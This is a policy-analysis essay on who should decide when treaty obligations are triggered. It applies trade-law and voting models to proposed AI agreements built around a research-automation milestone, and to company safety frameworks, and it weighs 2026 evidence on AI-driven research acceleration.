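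A burdened state in this example could think the condition 60 percent likely to hold and still not declare it. Good-faith review would find nothing wrong, because the state would be weighing its own costs honestly. If the parties want a declaration at 10 percent, they have to write into the treaty that a 10 percent probability is enough. If they write only "if the condition holds", the state may wait for a much higher probability.

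Giving the decision to the other parties would replace one bias with another. In the example, they gain 4 from a false activation, perhaps because they win customers from a rival that has had to stop work, so they would declare that the clause applies even without evidence. Under the exception, they lose nothing when a real emergency goes unrecognized, so they would never agree that there was one.

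The WHO's record gives some support to treating missed activations as the more harmful mistake when the danger can spread. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* notes that critics accused the WHO of causing unnecessary fear when it declared swine flu an international emergency in 2009. After the 2014 Ebola epidemic, reviewers suggested that better preparation and a faster, more coordinated response might have prevented most of the 11,000 deaths. Neither case isolates the harm of a wrong declaration, since swine flu was a real epidemic and the failures over Ebola involved much more than the timing of an announcement.

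### Escape clauses and incomplete contracts

Economists and political scientists have studied clauses that lift duties in much more detail than clauses that create them. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that negotiate a trade agreement without knowing how much pressure for protection they will face at home. An escape clause makes the agreement easier to reach and more durable, but only if a government must give something up to use it. Governments use the clause constantly if they have to give up too little, while a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement if it would have to give up too much.

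The threshold model produces a similar result. Suppose the invoking state has to pay 0.6 each time it uses the exception, whether or not the condition holds. Its threshold rises from 0.17 to (0.2 + 0.6) / 1.2, or 0.67, the threshold the parties would choose jointly. At a charge of 1, it would never use the exception. The charge makes the state more careful about claiming an emergency, so nobody has to investigate whether one exists.

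For a duty-creating clause, the equivalent is a reward for declaring. In the illustration, a payment of 4.2 would lower the burdened state's threshold from 0.625 to 0.10. The payment would have to stay below 5, the cost of a false activation to that state, or the state would gain by declaring when nothing had happened. Charging states for not declaring could also work in theory, but they would have to pay even in ordinary years, when the condition did not hold. Disease reporting mixes these incentives in practice. According to Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani's *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (2014), a government that reports an outbreak risks trade and travel restrictions but may also receive vaccines and other medical help.

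Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, asked when a treaty should require a government to prove its claim and when the government's word should be enough. In their model, only the government knows how much political pressure it faces, but others can check its claim at a cost. The best agreement lets the government set tariffs freely up to a cap and requires proof of that pressure before it goes higher. The more its tariffs can hurt foreigners, the lower the cap should be and the more the agreement should rely on proof. Consistent with this prediction, WTO data show that where an importing country has more market power, its tariff caps tend to be lower and it uses emergency safeguards more often.

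This reasoning favours outside checks on a duty-creating clause whenever a government's silence could seriously harm other countries. But a government that wants to avoid a duty has a reason to keep its records closed. A treaty that creates duties therefore needs rights of inspection, which a trade safeguard can largely do without because a government that wants to exceed its tariff cap has a reason to open its records.

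The case for a strong outside judge also depends on how well informed the judge is. *Trade Agreements as Incomplete Contracts* (Maggi 2011) summarises work on agreements that cannot provide for every contingency. If a court has accurate information, governments do best to leave gaps in the agreement and let the court fill them. If its information is poor, they should write rigid or vague terms and forbid the court to complete them. If the quality of its information is intermediate, they should write vague terms and let the court interpret them. The threshold formula takes *p* as given, so it cannot be used to work out how much authority a badly informed judge should have.

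Maggi's summary also covers rules that let a government depart from its commitment if it pays damages. Such rules tend to work better when the parties are very uncertain about the benefits of performance. A duty-creating clause could let a state pay instead of performing. However, governments lack an efficient way to compensate one another and often retaliate with tariffs, which are wasteful. Payment would also be a poor substitute where the duty exists to prevent irreversible harm.

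### Voting by five assessors

Suppose a treaty appoints five assessors to decide whether its activating condition holds. Each has an 80 percent chance of detecting the condition when it holds and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm when it does not. If they judge independently, the binomial formula gives the chance that any given number of them will vote to declare that the condition holds. For example, the chance that a majority detects the condition when it holds is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵, or 94 percent.

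The last two columns of the table assume that, half the time, all five assessors follow the same data and give the same answer, which is as accurate as a single assessor's. These figures are also illustrative.

| Votes needed | Detection, independent | False alarms, independent | Detection, half shared | False alarms, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.97% | 41% | 90% | 25% |
| Two | 99.3% | 8.1% | 90% | 9.1% |
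| Three (majority) | 94% | 0.9% | 87% | 5.4% |
| Five (unanimity) | 33% | 0.001% | 56% | 5.0% |

The best voting rule depends on the losses and on how likely the condition was before anyone examined it. In the duty-creating example, the common losses are F = 1 and M = 9. If the starting probability is 10 percent and the assessors are independent, majority voting (three votes) has an expected loss of 0.06, compared with 0.08 if two votes are enough, 0.37 if one is enough and 0.61 if the vote must be unanimous. Above a starting probability of about 14 percent, requiring two votes has a lower expected loss than requiring three.

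Majority voting is also less vulnerable to a biased member. If the burdened state appoints one assessor who always votes no, a unanimity rule can never produce a declaration, but a majority rule still detects the condition 82 percent of the time. If a rival's appointee always votes yes, a one-vote rule produces a declaration every time, while under majority voting false alarms rise to about 5 percent.

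Independence is a demanding assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces the mathematics to Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a large enough group of independent voters, each right more often than not, is almost certain to reach the correct answer. Secret ballots and separate offices do not make voters independent, because they may still rely on the same evidence or methods and tend to make the same mistake when the evidence is misleading. In the table, sharing data half the time raises a majority's false alarms from 0.9 to 5.4 percent and more than doubles its misses. Five assessors who always followed the same data would be no more accurate than one.

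A duty-creating clause makes this worse if the burdened state supplies the evidence. Suppose the state hides all evidence that the condition holds. Each assessor then sees the evidence of an ordinary year and has a 10 percent chance of voting to declare. A majority would do so only 0.9 percent of the time, so the group would perform worse than one assessor alone. Adding members would not help, but a second source of evidence might. The SARS outbreak showed that governments have less incentive to hide disease when the WHO can get information from other sources.

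### Strategic declarations by rivals

Everyone in the threshold model answers honestly on the evidence, even if their costs differ. Real governments also try to exploit a judge's mistakes. In the trade model that Maggi describes, an importing country is tempted to protect its industry when it should not, hoping the court will err, and the exporting country is tempted to file a complaint when it should not. Disputes become more common as the court becomes less accurate. Under a duty-creating clause, a rival could complain to make a competitor stop work, or to get confidential records during the inspection that follows. A fee for unsuccessful complaints would discourage this, but it would also deter poorer countries with reasonable suspicions.

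The model also leaves out bargaining. In *Trade Disputes and Settlement* (Maggi and Staiger 2018), governments can settle before a ruling or agree on something else afterwards. A burdened state might settle with the one government ready to complain, while the remaining parties would still face the danger. If any party can complain, the state has to satisfy all of them.

The formula treats the decision as a single choice, but a judge may be able to wait for better evidence or reverse a declaration that proves wrong. Waiting does little harm if the danger grows slowly but great harm if it grows quickly. Meanwhile, the burdened state may stay just below the trigger or split one activity into several smaller ones, as presidents have done by treating successive military strikes as separate hostilities.

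Finally, someone has to set F and M. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, governments can agree on what a government must give up to use the escape clause partly because neither knows which of them will need it. The parties to a duty-creating clause would likewise find it easier to agree on a threshold before they knew who would bear the duty.

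## Who would judge an AI research automation milestone under current proposals?

An AI research automation milestone is a stated level at which AI systems do AI research. An agreement could use one as its trigger condition. Governments would have no obligations under the agreement until AI systems reached that level, and would then have to pause development, admit inspectors or start negotiating.

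Supporters of such agreements worry about a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which can then do even more of the research. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, automating AI research could by itself speed up progress so much that the other threats it covers develop very quickly.

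A conditional agreement may also be easier to sign than an immediate one, because a government that doubts the milestone will ever be reached gives up little by promising to act if it is. But that government also has little reason to prepare, and may resist once keeping the promise requires major sacrifices.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues against waiting until an AI system has a dangerous ability before imposing limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI much more capable than humans. They write that nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire a dangerous ability, so a limit that depends on that ability may come too late. Once a system can do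 much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how companies train new systems, which requires more invasive inspections.

Only one of the three international proposals below takes effect at an AI research automation milestone. The other two rely mainly on compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Inspectors can measure compute more easily than a model's research ability.

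### MacAskill's expert panel

In January 2026 the research organisation Forethought published a plan by the philosopher William MacAskill for governing an "intelligence explosion". He uses the term for a period in which AI speeds up technological development as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, leaving governments months or a few years to deal with the consequences. He describes the plan as work in progress.

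The trigger is the start of that period. MacAskill suggests benchmarks as guidelines, which could include tests of AI systems, AI investment figures and macroeconomic indicators, but a panel of leading experts would make the final decision. The United States would have committed in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month once the panel declared the threshold crossed, and would use the month to hold an international convention.

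Delegates would draft treaties on subjects that are little regulated now, such as further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital minds. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and refrained from aggression such as stealing AI models. MacAskill thinks the United States would probably still have the final say on the treaties.

He wants the panel to act before AI poses a serious risk of taking control and before one country has become far more powerful than the rest. But he also wants it to wait until politicians can see that an intelligence explosion may be close and AI systems are good enough to help with the negotiations. The panel therefore has to judge political conditions, which no benchmark measures, as well as the technology.

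MacAskill does not say who would appoint the panel, how it would vote, what company records it could see or whether anybody could challenge its decision. Appointment matters because the United States would bear most of the burden of a pause. If the American government chose the members, it could pick sceptics, while rival governments would gain from an American pause even if the panel was wrong. Many leading experts also work for companies that would have to stop their research.

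A reader who commented on the plan raised two objections to the trigger. The panel might declare an intelligence explosion too early because AI systems had met some benchmark, even though progress was plainly not exploding. Or the explosion might never come, and governments waiting for it would neglect dangers that built up gradually.

The plan partly answers the objection that the panel might declare too early, since benchmarks only guide the panel and experts can decline to declare when the scores are misleading. MacAskill also sees no significant downside to holding the convention if progress turns out to be slower than he expects. If the only harm from a false activation is an unnecessary month-long pause, the panel should accept quite weak evidence. Under the formula for weighing the two kinds of error, the panel should declare once the condition is about 5 percent likely to have been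 met, if a missed activation would do 20 times as much harm as a false one.

A false activation, however, would probably do more harm than the loss of a month. The plan provides for one convention, which could be extended, but it is unclear whether it could be repeated. If delegates met too early, they would negotiate with less information and weaker AI assistance, and a government that had paused for nothing might refuse to pause again. These risks would give the panel good reason to wait for stronger evidence, which makes the objection that it might never declare the milestone reached more serious.

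MacAskill's answer to that objection is less complete. He says governments could regulate AI before the convention, and that planning for the convention would encourage them to. This might limit the neglect, but it would not make a hesitant panel decide. A treaty could deal with the panel's hesitation by setting a date on which the convention meets even if the panel has declared nothing.

The effect of the panel's decision would also depend on the United States keeping its promise. MacAskill argues that a pause would serve American interests by making theft, supply disruptions and pre-emptive attacks by other countries less likely. He also suggests that AI researchers could form a union whose members would refuse to continue their research past the threshold unless the United States followed the plan. This would work only if the union accepted the panel's finding, and members would have to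 give up their own work to enforce the plan.

### AI safety institutes as judges

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up since 2023 to test advanced models, make the determination. The paper reviews earlier proposals and outlines a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would ideally cover civilian and military models.

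The treaty has two triggers, and the institutes control both. The first is a compute threshold, which the institutes set and revise. They also decide how to calculate it and may add other measures. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must submit to tests during development, including tests by institutes or other public bodies with access to the model's internal workings. The second trigger is a determination by the institutes that the model poses an unacceptable risk, in which case governments must ensure that its development is paused.

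Research automation is not a trigger in its own right, but Scholefield and colleagues mention AI development among the dangerous abilities that evaluators might test for. An institute could cite a model's ability to do AI development as a reason to fear losing control of it. The institutes would have to decide how much automation made the risk unacceptable, because the treaty outline sets no threshold.

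The outline is also unclear about what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. It says that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the duty to pause begins only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. An institute that is unsure whether the risk is acceptable could reasonably read the text as requiring a pause or as not requiring one.

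This will probably be the usual situation because the tests are immature. The British institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is likely to be safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to do harm in practice. An institute with only such tests to rely on would have wide discretion.

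Scholefield and colleagues describe an international network of institutes but not how its members would vote or settle a disagreement. One institute might do most of the judging. The most revealing tests require security clearance and deep access to a model, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. If so, the other institutes would have to recognise its results, and an American institute would decide whether an American company had to stop.

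A national institute would be more independent than the company, but it would belong to the government that bears the duty. It would be more like a ministry applying a security exception than a court with no stake in the result. The treaty also needs China's participation to be effective, but when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, only five institutions that together did similar work.

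The outline provides no way to appeal the institute's decision to order a pause. Governments would be responsible for enforcing the pause, and inspectors, possibly from an international institution, could check whether they had done so. Inspectors could establish that development had continued in breach of the pause, but could not decide whether the institute had been right to order it.

Some other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review give states a larger role. Under a draft by Miotti and Wasil, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review a compute limit. Trager and others propose an international organisation that would certify countries that met common standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The organisation would judge a country's regulation rather than each model, so it would need less access to company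 secrets but might be slower to notice a dangerous model.

### A technical body under two vetoes

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed of the three proposals, with fifteen draft articles. Its main limits would apply as soon as the agreement entered into force. States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a little less than developers used for some leading models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Scher and colleagues chose these limits to stop progress before anyone builds an AI system that could automate AI research.

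A fixed number requires less judgment than a standard such as "unacceptable risk". The draft also avoids arguments about motive, because it treats any unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. But limits on compute become less useful as algorithms improve, so somebody has to revise them. Somebody also has to interpret the boundaries of the research that the draft restricts.

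The new institutions would be a Coalition Technical Body of experts and an Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China. The Council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto a decision of the technical body.

| Decision | Who makes it | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a training run above 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both agree | None stated |
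| Pausing an approved run that shows worrying abilities | Technical body | Veto by either Council member |
| Changing the compute limits urgently | Head of the technical body | Lapses after 30 days without Council approval |
| Inspecting a suspected secret site | Council | Inspected and requesting states both approve the inspectors |
| Finding that a state has broken the agreement | Council | None outside the Council |
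| Sabotaging or attacking a dangerous project | Any member state | Council review |
| Withdrawing from the agreement | The withdrawing state | Twelve months' notice and loss of its large AI chip clusters |

The technical body's power to pause an approved run comes closest to a milestone clause. The body may use this power when monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", a phrase the draft does not define. An unexpected ability to do AI research would presumably qualify. The body could also examine training data to check that nobody was training a model to automate AI research.

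The Council would be an outside judge with considerable power over most countries. It could order a state that broke the agreement to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions against it. But the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues modelled their surprise inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. Their draft reverses this rule, much as the ordinary veto reverses the procedure for restoring sanctions on Iran.

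The proposal relies on other means to keep the two powers from cheating. Each would use its own intelligence agencies to verify compliance, and the technical body would share everything it learned with both. If either power concluded that the other was cheating, it could act alone.

The draft calls such measures "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to air strikes. A state may take them only where there is "credible evidence" of dangerous activity and the action is necessary and proportionate. This test is not self-judging, but the acting state applies it first. That state must publish the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. The Council reviews the action later, but an American or Chinese veto could block any finding against the acting state.

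As France's dispute with Djibouti showed, a duty to publish reasons would still help, because other governments could test them. But reasons and a later review offer little protection against a mistaken air strike. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines so that states might wait for a ruling before acting. An accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it believes its security requires.

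The withdrawal clause is self-judging, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty clause it copies. But a state that leaves would have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and would remain exposed to protective actions. These consequences should discourage withdrawal without anyone having to judge the state's reasons, provided the state does surrender or disable the chips.

### Companies that judge themselves

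The main current rules that refer to a research automation milestone are AI companies' safety frameworks, which let the developer decide whether the milestone has been reached. The latest version of Anthropic's framework took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It treats the threshold as met "if we determine" that either of two conditions holds.

One condition is that Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For this, Anthropic must observe or expect AI abilities to improve at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, is a substantial cause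 of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which may speed up progress by less. Even a well-informed outsider would find the condition hard to check, because it depends on how fast AI would have improved without AI assistance.

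The company can also change the definition. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for research automation among the changes since its previous report. A treaty party that could rewrite the trigger condition by itself would have more freedom than any self-judging clause in a trade or investment treaty allows.

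Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans stronger security, comprehensive monitoring of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published risk reports with outside review. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone. The first version of the policy, from 2023, was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

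Whether Anthropic must obtain an external review depends partly on its own judgment. A review is required when a risk report covers a model that the company has concluded crosses the threshold and the public version of the report omits important information. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that no model has crossed the threshold, the requirement does not apply. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can still request a review at any time. Anthropic gave the trust this power in April 2026, along with the right to approve the reviewers.

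Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can publicly disagree with the company but cannot overrule it. The chief executive and the responsible officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve it if the case for proceeding depends heavily on risks that competitors already create.

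In November 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had access to a private version of the August report and other confidential data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The policy did not require Anthropic to adopt that view.

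Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus, which bases the determination on what Anthropic expects from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers both expected and observed acceleration.

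A party that bears a duty usually has a reason to declare late, yet Anthropic declared on the basis of a forecast. This does not show that self-judgment would work in a treaty, because the declaration did not require a pause, and a company selling shares risks lawsuits if it withholds important facts from investors. A government deciding whether to halt its own AI industry would have much more to lose and would face no comparable legal risk.

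OpenAI and Google DeepMind also kept the decision inside the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 gave the decision to the chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group. A committee of the board could review it. One sign that AI had reached OpenAI's highest level was that it produced a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 described AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. It left the review of safeguards to the company's governance bodies.

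These definitions differ enough that the companies could reach their thresholds at different times even if their models were equally capable. A treaty would need a single definition and someone other than the developer to apply it.

In its own policy, Anthropic says that the best long-run arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is adequate. It recommends that countries harmonise their standards of evidence where they regulate separately. Until such a system exists, independent auditors could do some of this work under voluntary arrangements.

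| Proposal | Trigger condition | Who decides | Effect | Means of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's convention | Start of an intelligence explosion | Expert panel, guided by benchmarks | One-month US pause and an international convention | None stated |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Unacceptable risk from a model above a compute threshold | AI safety institutes | Governments pause the model's development | None stated |
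| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Compute limits, or worrying abilities in an approved run | Technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Ban on the run, or a pause | Complaint to the Executive Council |
| Anthropic's policy | AI that could replace its researchers, or AI-driven doubling of progress | Anthropic | More security, monitoring and reporting | Outside review that cannot overrule the company |

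### What governments have said

Governments moved towards outside checks in November 2026 but did not agree on who would do the judging. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Such oversight would rule out leaving every decision to the developer or its government, but the overseer could be an expert panel, a network of institutes or an international agency.

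A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a Manchester Compact, which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, which is close to the event that a research automation milestone is meant to mark. Negotiators would still have to decide whether the independent checkers could order a pause or only publish their findings.

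Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The call sets no common risk limits, so an outside tester has no agreed threshold to apply. The words "where appropriate" may also let each signatory decide when to allow a test.

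## How would each kind of judge handle the evidence of late 2026?

Suppose a treaty requires a country that hosts an AI developer to halt the training of more capable models and admit inspectors once AI systems do most AI research work. Here are three illustrative ways to write the activation clause, none taken from a real proposal.

- Draft A: "These duties apply when the host state considers that AI systems do most of the AI research work at a developer in its territory."
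- Draft B: "These duties apply when AI systems do most of the AI research work at a developer in the host state's territory. Any party may ask the Tribunal to rule on whether they do."
- Draft C: "These duties apply when the Expert Panel determines that AI systems do most of the AI research work at a developer in the host state's territory."

Draft A is self-judging, Draft B is objectively reviewable, and Draft C names a determining body. Most of the published evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, so the host state is the United States. Under all three drafts, someone has to decide what "most of the AI research work" means, and the answer depends on how the work is measured.

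### Counting completed tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step work on a computer, finish research tasks without human help. In October they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users.

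If "most" means more than half, the October figures are just below the threshold. But the rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to give the agents, so it can change even if the agents don't. Suppose a laboratory gives its agents two monitoring tasks for every task of writing serving code. They would complete 61 percent of the tasks at OpenAI's success rates, but only 43 percent if the ratio were reversed. A developer that wanted to stay below half could assign more of the easy tasks to its staff.

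The choice of task length is also arbitrary. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, looked for alternatives to forecasts based on the length of coding task AI can handle. They found it unclear what length would mean that a company no longer needed human programmers, or whether any finite length would.

### Measuring the share of the work

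OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition and graded the result. The definition doesn't specify how much of OpenAI's research such a system must do.

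Another September figure matches the wording of the drafts more closely. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation, or 76 percent of the total working time. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than humans, so by this measure AI systems reached the milestone during the summer.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent can spend hours on something a person would have abandoned in minutes. Let *q* be the value of an agent's hour compared with a human's. The agents' share of the work is then 3.1*q* / (3.1*q* + 1), which is more than half whenever *q* is above 0.32. OpenAI gave no estimate of *q*. Spending doesn't supply one either, although Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79%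 of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent time a day.

A judge could also look at which parts of research agents do. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six categories of AI research defined by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of it. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the report needed at least one human intervention. A judge who thinks that choosing what to study is the core of research would conclude that humans still did most of it.

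### Measuring the speed of progress

The most detailed outside evidence concerns Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work at the company, about fifteen staff interviews and internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It also reports that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

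The central measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR found it rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

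*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. A simple model relates speed to the share of work AI does. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then runs 1 / (1 − *s*) times as fast, so a speed-up of *S* requires AI to do at least 1 − 1/*S* of the work. Doubling the speed requires at least half, and a speed-up of 1.7 requires at least 41 percent. If AI caused all of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would imply minimum shares of 23 to 67 percent.

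The model ignores limits on computing power and assumes nothing can substitute for the human part of the work. Specialists disagree about such assumptions. Kwa used Anthropic's code output to estimate how much more its researchers achieve with AI, but notes that others at METR dispute the modelling behind the estimate.

A clause about speed also needs a baseline. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. If a treaty had set 6 points a year as the normal rate, reasoning models alone would have more than doubled that rate before OpenAI's researchers made much use of agents.

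In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give another reason for caution. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's estimate mainly covers the checkable kind. They also argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. That would be a reason to choose a different trigger condition, but a judge applying one of these drafts would only have to ask who was doing the research.

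| Measure | Figure | Do AI systems do most of the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks completed unaided | 46% | No |
| Monitoring tasks completed | 79% | Yes, for this kind of work |
| Hours worked | 76% by agents | Yes, if an agent's hour is worth at least a third of a human's |
| High-level planning | Minimal part of agents' output | No |
| Speed-up from AI | 1.7 times | Unclear; at least 41% in the simple model |

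### What each judge would probably decide

Under Draft A, the American government could easily defend a decision not to make a declaration. Agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks and people still directed the research, so that decision would pass both good-faith review and the plausibility test. A declaration based on hours worked would also pass.

Anthropic's statements show how quickly a self-judging party can change its answer. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes an early November stock market filing in which the company said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. About a week later, the company declared, based on forecasts, that it had met the threshold. A government under Draft A could just as easily use uncertain forecasts to justify waiting.

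A tribunal under Draft B would have to choose a measure before weighing the evidence. The word "work" suggests measuring the share of work, but the tribunal would still have to decide whether to count hours, finished tasks or decisions. Different tribunals could easily choose differently, as they did over Argentina's economic crisis. On the published evidence, a complaint against the United States would probably fail. The complaining state would have to show that an agent's hour is worth at least a third of a researcher's, but OpenAI holds the records that could prove it.

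OpenAI's statements would help the complainant but would be less conclusive than they look. Courts often trust a party's admissions because they damage its own case. That reason is weaker here, because OpenAI published its figures when no duty depended on them, and a company that sells AI has reasons to present its agents as capable. Once a high figure could halt its training runs, OpenAI would have an incentive to report lower ones.

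An expert panel under Draft C could design its own measurement instead of choosing among the companies' figures. For instance, it could estimate *q* by having researchers grade the usefulness of each session in a random sample of agent sessions. But experts with good access may still disagree. METR went no further than "plausible" about Anthropic's July models. Cotra, however, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version that the company had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

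The panel's decision would therefore depend on how much certainty the treaty required. If the panel had to think it more likely than not that the condition was met, the vote could go either way. If a 10 percent probability were enough, as in the earlier example of a duty-creating clause, the panel should probably make the declaration.

It would also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. METR, Cotra, and Lifland and colleagues all found substantial acceleration, but Cotra relied on METR's assessment and Lifland and colleagues called it their biggest single source, so the three findings are far from independent.

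Forecasts would have been a poor substitute for measurement. Less than three months before their November update, even the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' model forecasts gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. A panel of the same people, meeting in August without access to company data, would probably have decided that the milestone was some way off.

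### What each judge could see

METR's assessment comes closest to a trial of Draft C. According to METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic provided data on training methods, the compute used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. But according to Lorica, METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

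Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

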